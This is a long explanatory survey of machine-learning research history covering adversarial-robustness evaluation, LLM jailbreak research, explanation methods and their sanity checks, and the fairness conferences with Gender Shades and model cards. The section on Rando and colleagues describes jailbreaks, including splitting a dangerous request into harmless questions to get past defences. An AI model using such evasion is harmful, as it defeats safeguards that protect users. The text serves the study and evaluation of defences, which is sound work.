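Adversarial training held up when Athalye and colleagues tested it. They measured 47% accuracy under attack for the network of Mądry and colleagues and could not disprove any of the claims made for it. Another defence built on adversarial training also survived, though its claims were much weaker. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training reduced accuracy under attack to 30%, because the combined network had been trained against a weak attack and had never learned to resist a strong one.

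Each paper proposing a failed defence had reported attacks on its own method, and reviewers had accepted the results. Yet some of the papers contained warning signs. An attacker who can see inside a network should do at least as well as one who can't, but the thermometer paper reported 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access and only 67% against images made for a different network. Another paper tested its defence with a single-step attack, which is unsuitable for a network that changes at random. The paper on random resizing dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible, but that attack worked.

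The re-test disproved each paper's claim about an attacker with full access, but it didn't prove that all seven methods are useless. Athalye and colleagues accept that the patch-based transformation may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it works. Another of the seven was a method for detecting adversarial examples, and its developers said they had not intended it as a defence. Defense-GAN, which failed only partially, kept 55% accuracy on images of handwritten digits, although Athalye and colleagues argue that a perfect version of it would have scored 0%.

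### New rules and a standard test

A single successful attack breaks a defence, so defenders must show that no attack can succeed. Athalye and colleagues therefore asked researchers to state exactly what the attacker knows and may change, to make claims specific enough to test, and to release their code and trained models. At the time, complete code was available for only four of the nine defences. Above all, they asked researchers to try adaptive attacks, which are designed by someone who has seen the finished defence.

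They also recommended counting an image as a failure if any of several attacks succeeds on it. Suppose one attack fools a model on the first 50 of 100 images and another on the remaining 50. The model scores 50% against each attack, but an attacker who can use both fools it on all 100 images.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) expanded such advice into a longer set of guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They also argued that robustness is worth studying even without a real attacker, because it measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy misses. On some tasks machines are more accurate than people, yet an adversary can often reduce their accuracy to that of random guessing. This argument made the subject relevant to researchers who had no interest in security.

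Guidelines alone did not make evaluations reliable. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues examined several newer defences whose authors had tried adaptive attacks, and still broke many of them. Croce and colleagues noticed that the same features kept recurring in defences of this kind, so their public leaderboard, RobustBench, excludes networks that have no usable gradient, behave randomly or run a search while classifying an image. These exclusions closely match the three causes of obfuscated gradients. Croce and colleagues concede that the rules could shut out a good defence, but consider reliable scores more important than openness to every method.

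RobustBench tests each model with AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks. Three use gradients, and the fourth only observes the network's outputs. Each attack tries only the images on which the earlier ones failed. AutoAttack has no settings to adjust, so authors cannot weaken the test by choosing them badly. The organisers run it themselves, and it gave lower scores than the original papers reported for almost all models. They also accept results from outside researchers who find a better attack, because authors might otherwise design defences to beat AutoAttack alone.

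When *RobustBench* appeared at NeurIPS in 2021, its leaderboard held more than 120 evaluations. Most of the models came from papers at leading machine learning and computer vision conferences. A doctoral student could now take a published model, change one part of the training and find out within days whether the score had improved. Reviewers already knew how to judge this kind of experiment.

Such papers still appear. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its training method with others published between 2020 and 2025. With a small network on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of the benchmark, its average of ordinary and robust accuracy is 42.5%, compared with 42.0% for a method from 2025. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests an add-on for existing networks against rival add-ons from 2025 and 2026. Both papers use AutoAttack, which *Neither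 Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls the standard tool. Rahimi and Recht's complaint about "beating benchmarks" would apply to many of these papers, although ineffective defences are now much less likely to score well on the benchmark.

### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2018

The best score on the leaderboard was 66.56% in March 2021. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% with a larger network and 300 million artificial training images. Two months later, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, raised the record from 73.71% to 75.28%, but the network still misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack.

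That record was still the highest in July 2026, according to a survey of the leaderboard in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The 98 CIFAR-10 models in the survey all date from 2018 to 2024. This suggests that progress on the headline score has stalled or that researchers have lost interest in it, though newer models may not have been added to the leaderboard.

Without retraining the network, Amini and colleagues added a step that replaces internal signals close to their average with the average itself, on the theory that such small variations help an attacker more than they help the classifier. The step has no gradient for the signals it replaces, a property that misled researchers in 2018. AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, which reduces the risk of the same mistake, but the last 1.57 points are still a little less certain than the others.

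Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. The record model classifies 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes. Bunzel found that the average robust model on the leaderboard scored 12.0 percentage points below the best ordinary one. Part of this gap comes from differences in network design, and the average fell to 7.6 points when he compared each robust model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. He complains that papers on robustness rarely report either comparison, so a company can't tell how much accuracy it would lose by using a robust model.

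Bartoldson and colleagues asked why such a simple problem was still unsolved. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula to the results. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Even with unlimited data, reaching that level by scale alone would take about 10^30 calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading chips. These figures are extrapolated from current methods, and a better method could change them.

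They then showed people a sample of the attacked images. Human accuracy also seemed to level off near 90%, because the attack had changed about one image in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted. The human study was small, and its images came from attacks on one unusually robust network. But if the estimate is right, a perfect score on the benchmark would be meaningless, and the record is about 15 points short of human performance instead of 25.

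The benchmark also covers only a narrow kind of robustness. Tape on a stop sign changes some pixels by far more than 8/255, so a network could score 100% and still miss the sign. Croce and colleagues describe resistance to tiny changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

### How many robustness papers there are

The July 2026 count of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS includes 298 frontier safety papers on adversarial robustness. Robustness was the largest area of safety research from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. But the count includes only 105 safety papers of any kind from 2020 to 2022, so robustness was the largest area with a few dozen papers.

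The figure of 298 also leaves out most of the work described above, because attacks on small image classifiers mostly count as reliability research. In 2021 Croce and colleagues reported more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples across all venues. Robustness was therefore an established field well before it became a noticeable part of frontier safety.

Adversarial robustness lost first place partly because of how the count divides the subject. Another 286 papers are counted under red-teaming (testing a model by trying to make it misbehave) and 199 under safeguards. Both areas deal with attacks and defences, mainly for language models. Together with adversarial robustness, they total 783 papers, more than the 657 on interpretability. Research on attacks kept growing, but much of it shifted to new systems and is now done under new names.

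### The argument that the problems have become harder

Four researchers doubt that this move has led to progress. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, prevent and measure than attacks on image classifiers. One of the four, Nicholas Carlini, took part in the 2018 re-test. ICML published the paper in 2026 as a position paper, and its full title now ends "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress".

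An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it keeps the change to the image within a set limit and the classifier gives the wrong label. Attacks on chatbots succeed if the reply is harmful, but nobody has a formal definition of "harmful". They also have no natural limit on what the attacker can do. Images need a limit because the correct label depends on the picture, so replacing a cat with a dog and getting the answer "dog" is not an attack. Instructions for a bomb are harmful whatever the user typed to get them, so researchers let the attacker type anything. Some also let the attacker retrain the model.

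Prevention is harder because adversarial training needs an automatic way to find the worst case, the "max" in Mądry and colleagues' formula. A program can change a pixel's brightness by a tiny amount but can't do the same to a word, which makes automatic searches over text inefficient. People who write prompts by hand still find better attacks. Developers therefore train their models largely against known attacks, and the first tests of some defences have overestimated their strength, much as in 2018.

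Measurement has also become less certain. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether a reply is harmful, and many of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as harmful, even a useless one. A defence with a filter similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same cases the judge misses. A model that refuses every request would also look safe. Companies also change their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a result.

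Rando and colleagues extend the argument to five other problems, including machine unlearning, the removal of something a model has learned. This used to mean removing the influence of one training record, for which exact methods exist. Developers now want to remove all dangerous knowledge about biological weapons while keeping the rest of biology, but nobody can precisely define the boundary between the two.

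The paper also answers several objections. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have moved from toy versions to real security problems. Rando and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that researchers who cannot solve the toy versions have little hope of solving the real ones. Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. They answer that a user can split a dangerous request into several harmless questions.

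Some researchers think layers of filters and monitoring can make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such layers protect users, but object that complicated, secret systems prevent the kind of rigorous testing that exposed the failures of 2018. Others point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues concede that this may be true of typical attacks, but maintain that the worst case has barely improved and that a determined attacker can still get most models to produce harmful text.

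On this last point, their evidence supports a weaker claim than the one in their title. If researchers cannot reliably measure the robustness of language models, they cannot be sure that it has failed to improve. Making a model harder to break would be real progress for a company whose attackers have limited time, even if every model still breaks eventually. The argument is more convincing as a criticism of how researchers test defences than of the defences themselves.

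Rando and colleagues want authors to say whether they are exposing a real danger or trying to understand attacks in general. For the second purpose, they recommend small problems with exact definitions, like the 8/255 limit. CIFAR-10 is a good argument for this advice, since the fixed limit allowed Athalye and colleagues to disprove published claims and later authors to measure their gains. It also shows the need for caution, because researchers had spent years raising the score before Bartoldson and colleagues found that about a tenth of the attacked images no longer matched their labels.

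## Explanation methods are put to the test

Unlike robustness researchers, interpretability researchers had no agreed score. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, found little consensus on what interpretability meant or how to evaluate it, even as the number of papers grew quickly. Researchers often relied on visual appeal when designing explanation methods for images. In 2018, researchers found that some popular methods produced convincing pictures even for networks that had learned nothing.

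### The debate at NIPS 2017

On 7 December 2017, in the same week as Rahimi's talk on alchemy, NIPS held a symposium on interpretable machine learning in Long Beach, California. NeurIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the announcement, described "an explosion of interest" in what networks learn and promised a moderated debate. Rich Caruana and Patrice Simard, both of Microsoft, argued that interpretability is necessary for machine learning, and Yann LeCun and Kilian Weinberger argued that it is not. Caruana and Simard were also two of the symposium's five organisers, according to the proceedings, also titled *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues, 2017).

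Caruana's main example came from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. A second model, trained on the same records, consisted of rules that a person could read, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. According to the magazine Nautilus, the hospital sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they almost never developed severe complications. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that kept these patients alive. Caruana and his colleagues reasoned that the neural network must have learned the same pattern, although nobody could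 see it there, and decided not to use the network on patients.

An ordinary test would not have caught the fault, because test records from the same hospital contain the same pattern. A model therefore scores better by rating asthma patients as low-risk. Caruana argued that people find such faults only if they can read the model.

LeCun answered that testing matters more than understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and drug trials proceed in stages so that researchers can stop them if too many patients die. He had made a similar point about telescopes and steam engines in his reply to Rahimi. He conceded that tests need care. In a conversation reported in *AI in Healthcare*, a blog post by Nabla, which sells AI software to doctors, he again said he trusted "testing and clinical trials".

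The pneumonia case is a good argument for reading a model before testing it on people, but it doesn't show that reading can replace the test. A clinical trial probably would have revealed the asthma fault, but only after some patients who needed intensive care had been sent home. Doctors can catch the fault in advance by reading the model's rule, though this works only because they already know the rule is absurd. If a model had overrated the risk of some obscure combination of blood values, a doctor might have read that rule and accepted it, whereas a trial could still have exposed the error.

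### LIME and SHAP

If a model is too complicated to read, an explanation method can approximate its behaviour near a single case. Suppose a network estimates a 7% risk of death for a pneumonia patient who is over 65 and has asthma. LIME fits a simple formula to the network's estimates for altered copies of this patient, giving more weight to copies closer to the real patient. In this example, each copy has a weight of 1 / (1 + *k*), where *k* is the number of changed details.

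| Patient | Network's estimate | Weight | Estimate from the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65, asthma (the real patient) | 7% | 1 | 7.5% |
| Over 65, no asthma | 12% | 1/2 | 11% |
| 65 or under, asthma | 3% | 1/2 | 2% |
| 65 or under, no asthma | 4% | 1/3 | 5.5% |

The formula with the smallest weighted sum of squared errors starts at 5.5%, adds 5.5 points if the patient is over 65 and subtracts 3.5 points for asthma. A real application has many more details to vary, so LIME draws a large random sample of copies and keeps only the few details that matter most.

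SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee presented at NIPS 2017, divides the credit differently. It approximates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payment among people who earned it together. The starting point is the patient of 65 or under without asthma, whose risk is 4%. Adding age first raises the risk from 4% to 12%, or by 8 points. Adding age after asthma raises it from 3% to 7%, or by 4 points. SHAP's value for age is the average, 6 points. The same calculation for asthma gives −1 and −5, an average of −3. The starting risk and the two averages add up to the network's estimate of 7% (4 + 6 − 3 = 7).

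Both methods would have exposed the asthma pattern in Caruana's neural network, but neither would have revealed the intensive care. They give different sizes for the pattern, 3.5 points and 3 points, because asthma affects the network's predictions differently in older and younger patients, which a single number can't express. SHAP also needs much more computation as details are added. Twenty details have more than a million combinations, so in practice programs estimate the values from a sample.

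Both methods depend on altered copies, which can be unlike any real case. Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built a classifier that discriminated by race when it received data on real people and used a harmless detail when it received artificial copies. The explanations then often pointed to the harmless detail. A company could do the same, so an inspector can't rely on such explanations if the company has a motive to cheat.

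### Saliency maps

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels. The simplest kind shows the gradient ∂*S*/∂*x* of a label's score *S* with respect to the image *x*.

For example, suppose an image has only two pixels, A and B, and the score is 3A + 0.1B. The gradient is then (3, 0.1), so the map marks pixel A strongly and pixel B hardly at all. In a deep network the gradient varies from image to image and the resulting map is often noisy, so researchers have developed many variants:

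- Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradients over a series of images between a blank one and the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two.
- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image.
- Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the network, which gives much sharper pictures.
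- GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, where the network works with larger regions of the image, and gives a coarse map.
- Guided GradCAM multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map to add detail.

Nobody knows the correct map for a real photograph, so a sharp map that outlines a bird could mean that the network recognised the bird by its shape, or only that the method draws outlines. People will probably still prefer the sharp maps.

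### The 2018 sanity checks

At NeurIPS 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues presented *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They couldn't check whether a map was right, so they destroyed what a network had learned and checked whether the map changed. If the map stayed the same, it could not have depended on what the network had learned.

They did this in two ways. In the weight test, they replaced the network's trained parameters with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also randomised single layers, leaving the others intact. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. This network could only memorise each image's label. It got more than 95% of the training images right but did no better than chance on new ones. They compared its maps with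 those of a network trained on the correct labels.

For the weight test, the team randomised Inception v3, a widely used network for photographs, in 17 steps. Both tests used smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothes. To compare two maps, the team ranked the pixels in each by importance and calculated how well the rankings agreed. They also used two measures of visual similarity.

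The plain gradient and GradCAM passed, since their maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. In the weight test, their maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. In the label test, guided backpropagation's maps changed somewhat, but they still marked most of the digit as evidence even though the network had learned nothing about digits. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a method whose maps of CT scans stay the same when the diagnoses are assigned at random. Such maps could not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

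The bird was still recognisable in the integrated gradients and gradient × input maps after many layers of Inception v3 had been randomised. But the signs of the maps' values, which distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it, were scrambled almost as soon as the randomisation began. An analyst would have noticed this by checking the numbers, but could have mistaken the map for a valid explanation by looking only at the picture.

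Multiplying the gradient by the input explains much of this. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so their product is 0 whatever the gradient is. The map therefore shows the shape of the digit even if the gradient is pure noise.

Adebayo and colleagues also examined a network whose single layer slides one 3×3-pixel filter across the image. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby filter positions switch on. These positions all behave alike in a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there, but they differ at an edge, which appears as a line in the saliency map. Saliency methods therefore behaved like edge detectors on this network even though its filter was random. An edge detector, an old image-processing tool, needs neither a model nor training data, yet its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps.

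The tests can rule a method out but cannot confirm that it is correct, since a map that changes when the weights do could still be wrong. Adebayo and colleagues described their work as a step towards stricter evaluation, not as a judgement of existing methods. The tests still had a practical advantage over theoretical criticism, because anyone with a trained network could repeat them on a new method.

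*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to networks that locate several objects in one picture. It treats passing them as a minimum requirement for any explanation. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, lists the tests among its standard evaluation methods and notes that guided backpropagation had done well on other measures.

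However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of these tests depend on the images. If a picture contains a single object in the middle, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object. The study therefore put two objects into each picture, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good map had to mark the right object and ignore the other. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the weight test. The 2018 result remains a good reason not to trust a map by its appearance alone, but it is now weaker evidence that guided backpropagation is worse than other methods.

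### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thought that better explanation methods were the wrong goal. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), she argued that courts and hospitals should use models that people can understand without a separate explanation. Such a model might be a short list of rules, or a formula in which each factor adds a fixed number of points. A black box is either too complicated for anyone to understand or kept secret by a company.

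Rudin's main objection to explaining black boxes is that the explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it always matched the black box, people could use the explanation and discard the black box. In the pneumonia example above, the fitted formula gives 5.5% for a patient, while the network gives 4%. Rudin argues that if an explanation is wrong in one case in ten, a user who can't tell which case that is has no reason to trust it in the other nine.

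An explanation can also predict the model's answers correctly but give the wrong reason. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that race helped to predict them and concluded that COMPAS was biased. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula could use race to imitate a program that never receives it. Rudin argues that nobody outside the company, herself included, could check whether COMPAS uses race, whereas anyone could read a simple model and see whether it does.

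Her related criticism of saliency maps is that they show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In one of her examples, a photograph's saliency map for the label "Siberian husky" is nearly identical to its map for "flute". Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see this problem.

Complicated models also cause practical mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which staff enter by hand. If they mistype 1% of them, the chance of at least one error per defendant is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. The score also doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

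Rudin disputes the usual defence of black boxes, that they are more accurate. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data in tables whose columns mean something, such as age or blood pressure. She found three if-then rules, based mainly on age and past offences, that predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Reading the models, noticing errors in the records and correcting them brought larger gains. She also criticised DARPA, the US military research agency, for announcing its explainable AI programme with a diagram of the trade-off that wasn't based on any data.

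Rudin also proposed a rule for decisions that deeply affect people's lives. Before using a black box, the user would have to prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey Rudin co-wrote, predicts that the rule would almost eliminate black boxes from such decisions.

Caruana agrees with Rudin about the danger but not entirely about the trade-off. In the abstract of his 2018 talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, he wrote that the most accurate models are usually hard to understand, which limits what hospitals can safely use. His own pneumonia research nevertheless supports Rudin. In 2015 he and his colleagues returned to the subject with a newer type of readable model that was about as accurate as the best black boxes they tried. It contained the asthma pattern as a separate term that doctors could see and remove.

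Critics in medical ethics have suggested that preferring interpretable systems may be a "lethal prejudice", because patients could die who would have been saved by a more accurate black box. Hatherley and his co-authors reply that accuracy on a test set isn't the same as benefit to patients. A system helps only if doctors use it and understand its output well enough to act on it, so a less accurate but interpretable system could save more lives.

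Rudin's argument is strongest where an interpretable model can match the black box, as with COMPAS, and much weaker for images and text. She accepts that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision, but believes that researchers can build some interpretability into such networks without losing accuracy. No list of rules can summarise a contract or answer a question about it, so a ban on black boxes would prevent the automation of those tasks. Her proposed rule is also hard to apply, because a hospital would have to prove that no interpretable model is as accurate, including models that nobody has invented. A duty to make a serious attempt at building an interpretable model and publish the result would be more workable.

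### Whether explanations help people

A readable model is useful only if people read it correctly. Doshi-Velez and Kim had distinguished three ways to evaluate interpretability, which were to give real users their real task, to give people a simplified task, or to measure some property of the explanation without involving people. The 2018 sanity checks are of the third kind. They can show that a saliency map does not depend on the network, but not that a map that passes helps a doctor make better decisions.

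Simplified tasks are cheaper than trials with doctors or judges. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) gave 1,000 participants the steps of a model and asked them to work out its output, and then the output after a small change to the input. A defence lawyer would need to do roughly the same to find out whether a client's risk score would fall if one entry were different. Participants made more mistakes as the number of steps increased, which supports the intuition that short decision trees are easier to follow than neural networks.

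The 2021 survey cites experiments in which Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some participants could see the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's output, but no better at following its advice when it was good. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, people who could see the formula were less likely to correct it, apparently because they had too much information to take in. These results are a problem for Rudin as well as for the makers of explanation methods, because the formula was the model itself, not an approximation.

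Expertise does not solve the problem. In a 2020 study, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched and questioned data scientists using SHAP and a readable type of model. Many trusted the results too readily, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

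Explanations may still be useful despite these results, because most participants in such experiments have little at stake and only a few minutes to learn the system, whereas an engineer may work with the same model for months. According to the survey, a study of how organisations use explanations found that they are often used for internal troubleshooting and never reach the people the decisions affect. The evidence for giving explanations to patients or defendants is much weaker, and unlike engineers, they usually can't follow up a misleading explanation with further tests.

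### The area in 2025 and 2026

The 2018 tests are still in use, though authors sometimes conclude too much from them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier that produces its own saliency maps. The researchers randomised the network's weights, found that the maps changed greatly, and took this as a sign that the marked regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights.

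The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which holds the leading conference on natural language processing (NLP), chose "Explainability of NLP Models" as the special theme for its July 2026 conference, according to its call for papers, *Main Conference*. The theme had its own award and a planned session. ACL has chosen a theme in most years since 2020, so the choice reflects what the organisers wanted to encourage rather than how many papers researchers were writing on the subject. In the Stanford AI Index, papers on transparency and explainability only kept pace with the growth of the conferences between 2020 and 2025.

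In the call, ACL asks how to measure whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects the model's reasoning, as well as plausible to a person. Guided backpropagation had failed in 2018 because its explanations looked plausible but weren't faithful. ACL also asks whether explanations can reliably detect biased predictions, and whether researchers can design models that are "inherently more interpretable", as Rudin wanted. Doshi-Velez and Kim had complained in 2017 that nobody agreed on how to evaluate explanations, and nine years later ACL still listed this as an open question.

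ACL also kept its regular subject area for interpretability and analysis. It describes the theme as distinct from this area, but asks theme authors to study the internal workings of models, which is also the aim of mechanistic interpretability. An author studying what happens inside a language model could reasonably have chosen either.

Interpretability researchers have begun to check one another's work more systematically. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analyzing language models, holds its ninth edition alongside the EMNLP conference in Budapest this year. It has added a special track on the reproducibility and reliability of interpretability analyses, which includes a challenge whose submissions were due by 30 July.

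## Fairness and transparency get their own conferences

In 2018, researchers on fairness and transparency gained two conferences of their own. The Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) first met in New Orleans from 1 to 3 February. The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency followed on 23 and 24 February at New York University's law school. Its organisers called it FAT*, pronounced "fat star", and renamed it FAccT in 2020.

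### From workshops to a law school

AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, run AIES together. FAccT grew out of workshops. The best known, FAT/ML, had dealt with fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning for more than four years. Others covered recommender systems, language processing and the transparency of data and algorithms. The asterisk in FAccT's old name, FAT*, was a wildcard for all of these fields.

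In a January 2018 press release, FAccT announced that it would bring this technical community together with scholars from law, public policy and the social sciences. The programme had 17 peer-reviewed papers and six tutorials, and the organisers expected more than 450 people. The two keynote speakers were Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, and Deborah Hellman, a professor of law.

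One reason to involve other disciplines was that computer scientists had run into a problem they could not solve by themselves. Suppose a court uses a program to flag defendants who are likely to be arrested again. In group A, 50 of 100 defendants will be arrested again, and in group B, 20 of 100. The program seems fair because, in both groups, it flags 80% of the people who will be arrested again, and 80% of its flags are correct. But in group A it flags 50 people, ten of them wrongly, which is 20% of the 50 who will not be arrested again. In group B it flags 20 people, four of them wrongly, which is only 5% of the 80 who will not be arrested again.

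The program could equalise the wrongful flags only by giving up one of the other two equalities. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that such conflicts are unavoidable unless the groups have the same underlying rate or the predictions are perfect. Researchers can calculate what each choice sacrifices, but a court still has to decide which equality matters most. Lawyers and philosophers have argued about that for much longer than computer scientists have.

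Benthall (2018), who attended the first meeting, draws a similar conclusion in _Critical reflections on FAT* 2018_ and calls fairness "an inherently political question". He liked the mixture of disciplines but thought the conference too hopeful about technical fixes. Few papers directly criticised the large technology companies. More studied software used by city governments, such as a program that helps a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania decide which calls to investigate. The hotline paper won one of the two best paper awards, and the other went to a mathematical study of how much accuracy a classifier loses when it has to be fair.

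The 2020 ACM FAT conference added separate tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities, according to *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (2020), a participant's report. It also introduced CRAFT, a set of sessions for criticising the field itself.

### Gender Shades

The best-known paper of the first meeting was *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face in a photograph as male or female. The companies sold these programs as accurate, but outsiders could not see the code or the training data.

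Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the usual test images understated the problem. About 86% of the people in Adience, a common benchmark of faces, had lighter skin, so they collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They sorted the faces by sex and skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. They counted the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker. The table gives the share of faces that each program labelled wrongly.

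| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A single average hides these differences. Microsoft's program was wrong on 12.9% of darker-skinned faces and 0.7% of lighter-skinned ones, or 6.3% overall. On a set with as few darker-skinned people as Adience, the same error rates would average about 2.4%. Splitting the results by skin type alone, or by sex alone, would also have hidden the highest error rates. Face++, for example, did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men.

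Photograph quality varied by country, which could have explained some of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at the South African parliament separately, because its members had a wide range of skin types and its photographs were all of the same kind. The pattern remained, but they could not determine its cause without access to the companies' data.

Gender Shades contributed a set of photographs and a finding about products on sale. It proposed no new learning method and improved no score, so a reviewer looking for a better algorithm could easily have undervalued it. At AIES in 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported that all three companies it tested had released new versions of their products. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not tested, still had error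 rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The comparison suggests that being named publicly made the three companies act, although they might already have been working on improvements.

Benthall recalls that the speakers at the first meeting were proud that companies had improved their programs, while others there found it hard to celebrate better technology for automated surveillance. A woman whom the police track by camera may prefer a program that fails to recognise her. Measuring error rates can't settle whether anyone should use the program at all, and a conference shared with lawyers and sociologists is better equipped to discuss that disagreement.

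### Model cards

If Microsoft had published its error rates for each group, Buolamwini and Gebru would not have had to discover them. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors, including Gebru and Raji, presented at the 2019 conference, proposed that developers do exactly this. A model card is a document of one or two pages that accompanies a trained model. It has nine parts:

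- **Model details:** who built the model, when, which version it is and what type of model it is.
- **Intended use:** what the model is for, who should use it and which uses are out of scope.
- **Factors:** the groups, instruments and conditions that might affect performance, such as skin type, the camera or the lighting.
- **Metrics:** how the developers measured performance and why they chose those measures.
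- **Evaluation data:** what they tested the model on.
- **Training data:** what the model learned from, or at least how the data were distributed across the groups.
- **Quantitative analyses:** results for each factor separately and for combinations of factors.
- **Ethical considerations:** sensitive data, risks and possible harms.
- **Caveats and recommendations:** anything else a user should know, including tests that are still missing.

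The quantitative analyses apply the method of *Gender Shades* to any model. The paper includes two example cards. One is for a program that detects smiles in photographs, and gives its error rates by age and sex. The other is for Google's Perspective, which scores how "toxic" an online comment is. That card showed that an early version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and that a later version did much better.

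With such a card, an employer could check whether software for sorting job applications makes more mistakes with applicants over fifty. But developers write the cards themselves, and a company that has never tested its software on a certain group can leave that line blank. Mitchell and her co-authors conceded that a card's value depends on the developers' honesty.

Developers adopted model cards widely. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, made the cards a standard part of each model's page. In a 2024 study of about 32,000 of these cards, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that developers filled in the section on training most often. They were least likely to fill in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, although a cautious user needs the last two most.

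The developers of large language models expanded the model card into the system card, which also covers the filters and rules around a model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, ran to about 60 pages and described tests by more than 50 outside experts, who tried to get dangerous or offensive answers from the model. OpenAI left the model's size and the make-up of its training data out of the accompanying technical report. Large developers now routinely publish system cards with their main models, and these contain far more about dangerous behaviour than Mitchell and her co-authors had asked for, but often less about the data.

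### Disputes over company money

Gebru and Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team. Google had helped fund FAccT since its first meeting. In December 2020 Gebru left the company. She said Google had fired her for refusing to retract a paper on the risks of large language models or remove her name from it. Google said she had resigned, and its head of AI said the paper ignored too much relevant research. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, alleging that she had copied confidential files. The disputed paper appeared at FAccT in March.

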